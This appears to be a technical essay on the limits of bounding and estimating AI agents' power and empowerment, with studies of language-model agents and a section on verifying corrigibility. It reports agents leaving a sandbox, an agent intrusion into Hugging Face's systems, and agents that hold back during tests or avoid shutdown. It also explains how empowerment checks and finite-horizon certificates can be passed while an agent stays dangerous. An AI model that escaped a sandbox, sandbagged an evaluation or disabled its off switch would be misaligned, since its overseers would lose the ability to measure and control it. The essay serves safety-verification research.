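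Better mathematics won't tighten the bounds much, because Lobel and Parr prove that their bound on value is the best possible. Their proof uses two environments that differ only in what happens at one state. In the first, the state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the second, it also has a probability $\delta$ per step of moving to a permanent state with no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that improvements have to come from learning better models. A developer evaluating a single policy can concentrate on reducing errors along that policy's path, since only those matter, but POWER considers every policy, so errors matter wherever an agent could go.

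A leak can change a ranking as well. Suppose six buttons in Off do nothing in the model, but in reality each has a 1 per cent chance per step of moving the agent to one of the other six permanent outcomes, with a different outcome for each button. An agent that prefers one of these outcomes to Off keeps pressing its button until it gets there. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$, the POWER of Off is about 0.69 instead of 0.50, which puts it above the Office.

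Empowerment is sensitive to the same errors. If the distribution of results is off by at most $\delta$ for every input, standard bounds on entropy limit the error in capacity to $2\delta\log_2(n-1) + 2h(\delta)$ bits for $n$ results, where $h(\delta)$ is again the entropy of a yes-or-no question. For a million results and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 0.56 bits. Over 100 steps, an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 0.63. The limit on the error in capacity is then more than 20 bits, which is the largest capacity possible with a million results.

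A certificate can account for known uncertainty in the model. The model gives a range of probabilities for each transition, and the inequality for $v$ must hold for the values in that range that most favour the agent. If only the effects of the buttons in Off are uncertain, the bound rises only for Off and the states that can lead to it.

### When a transition is missing

The ranges help only with transitions that somebody has thought of. If the buttons in Off worked every time, the POWER of Off would be 7/8. The model's error for those actions would then be 1 instead of 0.01, and neither bound in the table would exclude anything. An action that the model omits isn't compared between the two environments, so $\delta$ could be 0 for every listed action even if the omitted one gives the agent a way out.

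Measurement reduces the first kind of error but not the second. If a lock stays shut in 30,000 independent attempts, one can be 95 per cent confident that it opens less than once in 10,000 tries, which is roughly the accuracy needed for POWER at $\gamma = 0.99$. But nobody would run this test on a door that is missing from the plan. One could allow for unknown exits by assuming that any action might lead to any state. The resulting bound would be sound, but every state would then have nearly the maximum POWER, so no useful agent would pass.

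In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and an investigation published the same month by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An environment model that treated OpenAI's test environment as isolated would have left out Hugging Face's systems.

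## Estimates for trained agents and language models

Upper bounds of this kind require a model of the environment. No such model exists for the open web, so researchers can't calculate what a language model with a browser could bring about there. They can still run the agent, record its actions and what followed, and estimate its influence from the record. Empowerment suits this method because estimating it requires only actions and results, not a list of goals.

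### Working out the action from the result

If an agent's actions make a difference, someone who sees the result can work out what the agent did. Variational estimators train a neural network, the decoder, to do this. It takes the result and returns a probability for every action that might have produced it. If $q(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ after result $s$, then

$$I(A;S) \;\ge\; H(A) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A \mid S)\right].$$

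The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Any error makes the right-hand side smaller, so an imperfect decoder gives a lower bound.

Suppose an agent in the Server room chooses each of the four outcomes equally often, so $H(A)$ is 2 bits. A decoder that always identifies the action gives a bound of 2 bits, which is the room's empowerment. If the decoder can't distinguish S3 from S4, it gives each a probability of 1/2 whenever either occurs, and the bound falls to 1.5 bits, although the agent can still reach all four outcomes.

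*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) used this bound to estimate empowerment. According to *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the method trains a decoder and a model that chooses action sequences, and adjusts the choices to make the bound as large as possible. It outputs one number per state, which approximates the highest bound found.

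Because that number is learned, it can be too high or too low. Ji and colleagues wrote their own version of the method because no public code existed, and found its estimates unstable and very large early in training. They also tried it on a simulated pendulum, where it did not find the peak in empowerment, which occurs when the pendulum points straight up.

### Picking the true future out of a batch

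Recovering whole sequences of actions becomes difficult when the actions are sentences or clicks. Contrastive estimators set an easier task. The network receives the present situation and the agent's action, together with $K$ candidate later states. One of these really followed, and the rest come from other runs. The network scores each candidate, and training raises the score of the true one relative to the others. If $f(x,y)$ is the score for situation and action $x$ with later state $y$, the estimate is the average of

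$$\log_2 \frac{e^{f(x,\,y)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x,\,y_j)}}.$$

Its expected value is at most the mutual information between $x$ and $y$, so this too is a lower bound. Because the sum in the denominator includes the true state's own term, the fraction can't exceed $K$. With batches of 256 candidates, the estimate therefore can't exceed $\log_2 256$, or 8 bits, however much influence the agent has.

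The program with logged keystrokes has about 332 bits of empowerment after 50 keystrokes, but a contrastive estimate from such batches would be at most 8 bits, so it could never reveal a violation of a 10-bit cap. Raising the estimate's upper limit by one bit requires twice as many candidates.

### How much samples can prove

Other estimators don't avoid this difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider every procedure that turns $N$ independent samples into a lower bound and is valid with at least 99 per cent probability, whatever the true distribution. They prove that for 50 or more samples, with a probability of at least 96 per cent, the result is no higher than

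$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A million samples can thus support a lower bound of about 47 bits at most. Proving that the keystroke program has 332 bits would take about $10^{49}$ samples.

The reason resembles the birthday paradox. Suppose someone draws 1,000 items at random from a pool and no item appears twice. A pool of 100 million equally likely items would give this result 99.5 per cent of the time, and so would practically any larger pool. Since the sample is not enough to tell these pools apart, a cautious estimate has to be based on a pool of about 100 million, which corresponds to 27 bits.

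The theorem covers procedures that assume nothing about the distribution. If an environment is known to have only ten states, as in the fork example, simple counting works well. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that subtracts one estimated entropy from another and can produce large values, but its result is not guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound on the true value.

When checking a cap on power, whether an estimate is an upper or lower bound matters more than its size. The information that an agent's behaviour transmits never exceeds its empowerment, so a valid lower bound on that information proves a violation if it is above the cap, but the agent may still exceed the cap if the bound is below it. Similarly, suboptimal POWER, which is calculated from trained policies, is not an upper bound on POWER.

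Records alone also can't provide the missing upper bound. An action that the agent takes on average once in 1,000 steps is absent from a record of 1,000 steps about 37 per cent of the time. Such a record contains no evidence of the action's effects, which could be as large as opening every door in the building.

### Language models in games, on websites and in customer service

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) applied a contrastive estimator to agents that read and write text. They measured effective empowerment, which is the information that one action carries about a later state under the agent's actual behaviour, averaged over the states the agent visits.

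A text encoder first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. The estimator then learns two scores for possible later states, one based on the observation alone and one based on the observation and the action. The reported figure is the average difference between the two scores, which reflects how much the action adds to the prediction. Both scores come from training on lower bounds, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

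Song and colleagues checked their estimates against direct calculation in two small games. In a 5-by-5 grid, an agent had to reach a square, in some layouts by moving boxes out of the way. In the Tower of Hanoi, it had to rearrange four disks on three rods. The estimates ranked states in much the same order as direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. When another language model rephrased the state descriptions, the estimator still did better than counting, which treats every new phrasing as a new state. But in one Tower of Hanoi comparison, the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, while direct calculation on the unaltered states gave 0.295.

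Asking a language model to estimate empowerment was much less accurate. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition and the recorded transitions, and its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high.

They then compared the estimates with how well the agents did their tasks. The agents in the games used GPT, Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The agents on WebArena, a set of copies of real websites, used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Those on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, used three sizes of Qwen2.5. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

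| Setting | How estimated empowerment related to task reward |
|---|---|
| Grid and Tower of Hanoi | Rose together across models, prompts and memory lengths |
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | No clear relationship |
| τ-bench: airline | Same order for all three models |
| τ-bench: retail | Reversed: smaller models had higher estimates |

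Song and colleagues suspect that the models struggled in the shopping tasks with reasoning about prices, not with getting around the site. In the retail tasks, where all three models succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time, the smaller ones invented many kinds of invalid requests. Each kind produced a different error message, so the agent's actions determined what it saw next, but this influence was useless to it.

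Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation with reward was only 0.39. This was higher than for simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, but it still suggests that one threshold would not suit every environment. The figures for individual websites also suggest this. All three OpenAI models had lower estimates in the shop's administration panel than in the shop itself, with GPT-4o averaging 0.46 bits as an administrator and 0.69 as a customer. Staff can normally change far more through such a panel than a customer can, but the estimate depends on how well each action predicts the pages that follow, not on how important those pages are.

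### Passwords and a leaking sandbox

Song and colleagues also tested whether the estimate rises when an agent gains access to something. They removed the automatic login from the administration panel, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its attempts, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20.

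The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, where only 22 entries were invalid. The estimator had been given no information that logging in mattered, so Song and colleagues suggest using it to screen for influential actions that developers haven't listed in advance.

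On the Reddit tasks, the Qwen model did badly but had a fairly high estimate. In 43 of 106 runs, it had left the copied website for outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. The researchers regard the estimate as inflated because the outside pages had nothing to do with the task. For a safety check, though, the high estimate was a useful warning. The record of the runs included transitions to the real site, which an environment model containing only the copied sites would have lacked.

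The estimator detected both cases after the fact, because it had to learn from runs in which agents had already logged in or left the sandbox.

### Low scores from agents that hold back

Effective empowerment measures only the influence that an agent exercises. Suppose an agent at the fork enters the Server room once in 1,000 visits, at random, and otherwise enters the Office. Its one-step effective empowerment is about 0.011 bits, while the fork's empowerment is 2 bits. A more accurate estimator wouldn't close this gap, because the low number is the correct value of effective empowerment.

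In the experiments, removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered the agents' estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting agents remember three previous steps raised it in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. The available moves were the same throughout. A developer could thus bring an agent under a threshold by changing its prompt, and a user could undo this by changing the prompt again.

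The gap between exercised and available influence also grew with difficulty. Song and colleagues calculated the maximum possible empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and found that the agents used a smaller share of it in tasks with more boxes or disks. If this continues in larger environments, the estimate will be least informative about an agent's potential in environments where nobody can calculate the maximum.

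A low score can mean that an agent lacks ability, has no reason to act or is deliberately passive during a test. These possibilities call for different responses, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between them.

### Agents trained to seek empowerment

Ji and colleagues tried to measure what an agent could do from each state, which they call potential empowerment, as opposed to the effective empowerment of a particular set of policies. They trained agents to move to states where potential empowerment is high.

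The method learns a set of skills, each of which is a policy that can respond to the agent's observations and is labelled by a list of numbers $z$. The agent draws a label at random and carries out that skill. A classifier then predicts the label from the state where the skill began and a later state. The classifier serves as the decoder does in a variational estimator, so its average success gives a lower bound on the information that the later state contains about the choice of skill. This information can't exceed potential empowerment, which is the most that any set of skills could achieve. A separate policy receives the lower bound as its reward and learns to reach states where many distinguishable skills are available.

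| Environment | Changes that count as results | Training steps per run | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ant in a walled arena with a ball | Any change to the ant or the ball | 500 million | To go to the centre of the arena |
| The same arena | Changes in the ball's position | 500 million | To go to the ball |
| Robot gripper with three blocks | Changes in the blocks' positions | 100 million | To go to the blocks |
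| Craftax-Classic, a survival game | Changes in the agent's inventory | 2 billion | To gather materials and make tools |

The two versions of the ant arena differ only in what counts as a result, and this difference determined where the ant went. In Craftax-Classic, agents unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run without any reward for them. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier agents exploring without outside rewards unlocked about 5.5.

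The game agents also built shelters and learned to dodge or kill enemies, since a dead agent has no empowerment. Gathering resources and staying alive are two of the drives that Omohundro expected of advanced systems. But these agents received a reward for empowerment itself, so their behaviour isn't evidence that agents with other goals would do the same.

The variants tested for comparison show that empowerment estimates can be too high or too low. In the ant arena, a more flexible classifier produced higher estimates, while the ant explored less and ended farther from the centre. Such a classifier can tell skills apart by tiny differences between states that give the agent no meaningful control. In Craftax-Classic, one variant trained its classifier on other pairs of states. Its empowerment estimate collapsed although the agent still unlocked many achievements, so a verifier who relied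 on that estimate would have passed a capable agent.

Ji and colleagues prove that their training procedure steadily improves the lower bound if the classifier is perfect at every round, which they acknowledge does not happen in practice.

### What training leaves open

Even an accurate measurement describes an agent only in the situations where it was observed. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider what a trained agent might do in a new situation. They define the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of these goals. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it can choose whether to shut down in a new situation.

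The fork example shows why this could happen. Suppose training took place entirely in the Office. The training rewards then don't constrain the values of Off or S1 to S4, so a compatible goal can give those five outcomes any values. If the values are independent uniform draws and the trained agent must now choose between Off and the Server room, Off is best with probability 1/5. Two agents that behaved identically in the Office could choose differently here.

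Unlike the results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which concern parameters that someone sets, this theory concerns goals that an agent learns. But it still requires weighting the compatible goals, and training may strongly favour some of them. Tarsney cautions that results that rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust an absence of bad behaviour in training, but it does not measure any particular agent.

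### Checking an arbitrary agent

A developer might respond by controlling outcomes while the agent is in use, as Overman and Bayati do with evaluators' scores, but their guarantee covers only the long-run rate of observed violations. A proof about the agent itself could also cover violations that have not happened yet.

Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The theorem covers arbitrary agents because an adversary may have modified the agent in any way. His definition of corrigibility requires an agent to shut down when asked, not to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not to seek its own shutdown, to build only helpers that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise to pursue its task.

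The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will ever finish. No algorithm can do this for every program. An agent could run a program in the background and disable its off switch if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent will ever disable the switch could therefore solve the halting problem. The same argument works for a cap on power if the agent instead enters the Server room when the program finishes.

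Proofs are still possible for particular agents and for restricted classes of agents. A policy that depends only on the present state of a finite environment can't run an unlimited background program, and a model checker can determine whether the policy ever enters a forbidden state. An agent that writes files and runs its own code is harder to restrict in this way.

Nayebi also shows that the question becomes decidable over a finite horizon. A verifier can then certify safety with a randomized algorithm whose running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that the safety claim is true without disclosing the private details behind it. But a certificate for 1,000 steps doesn't cover step 1,001, so an agent whose background program finishes at that step would pass.
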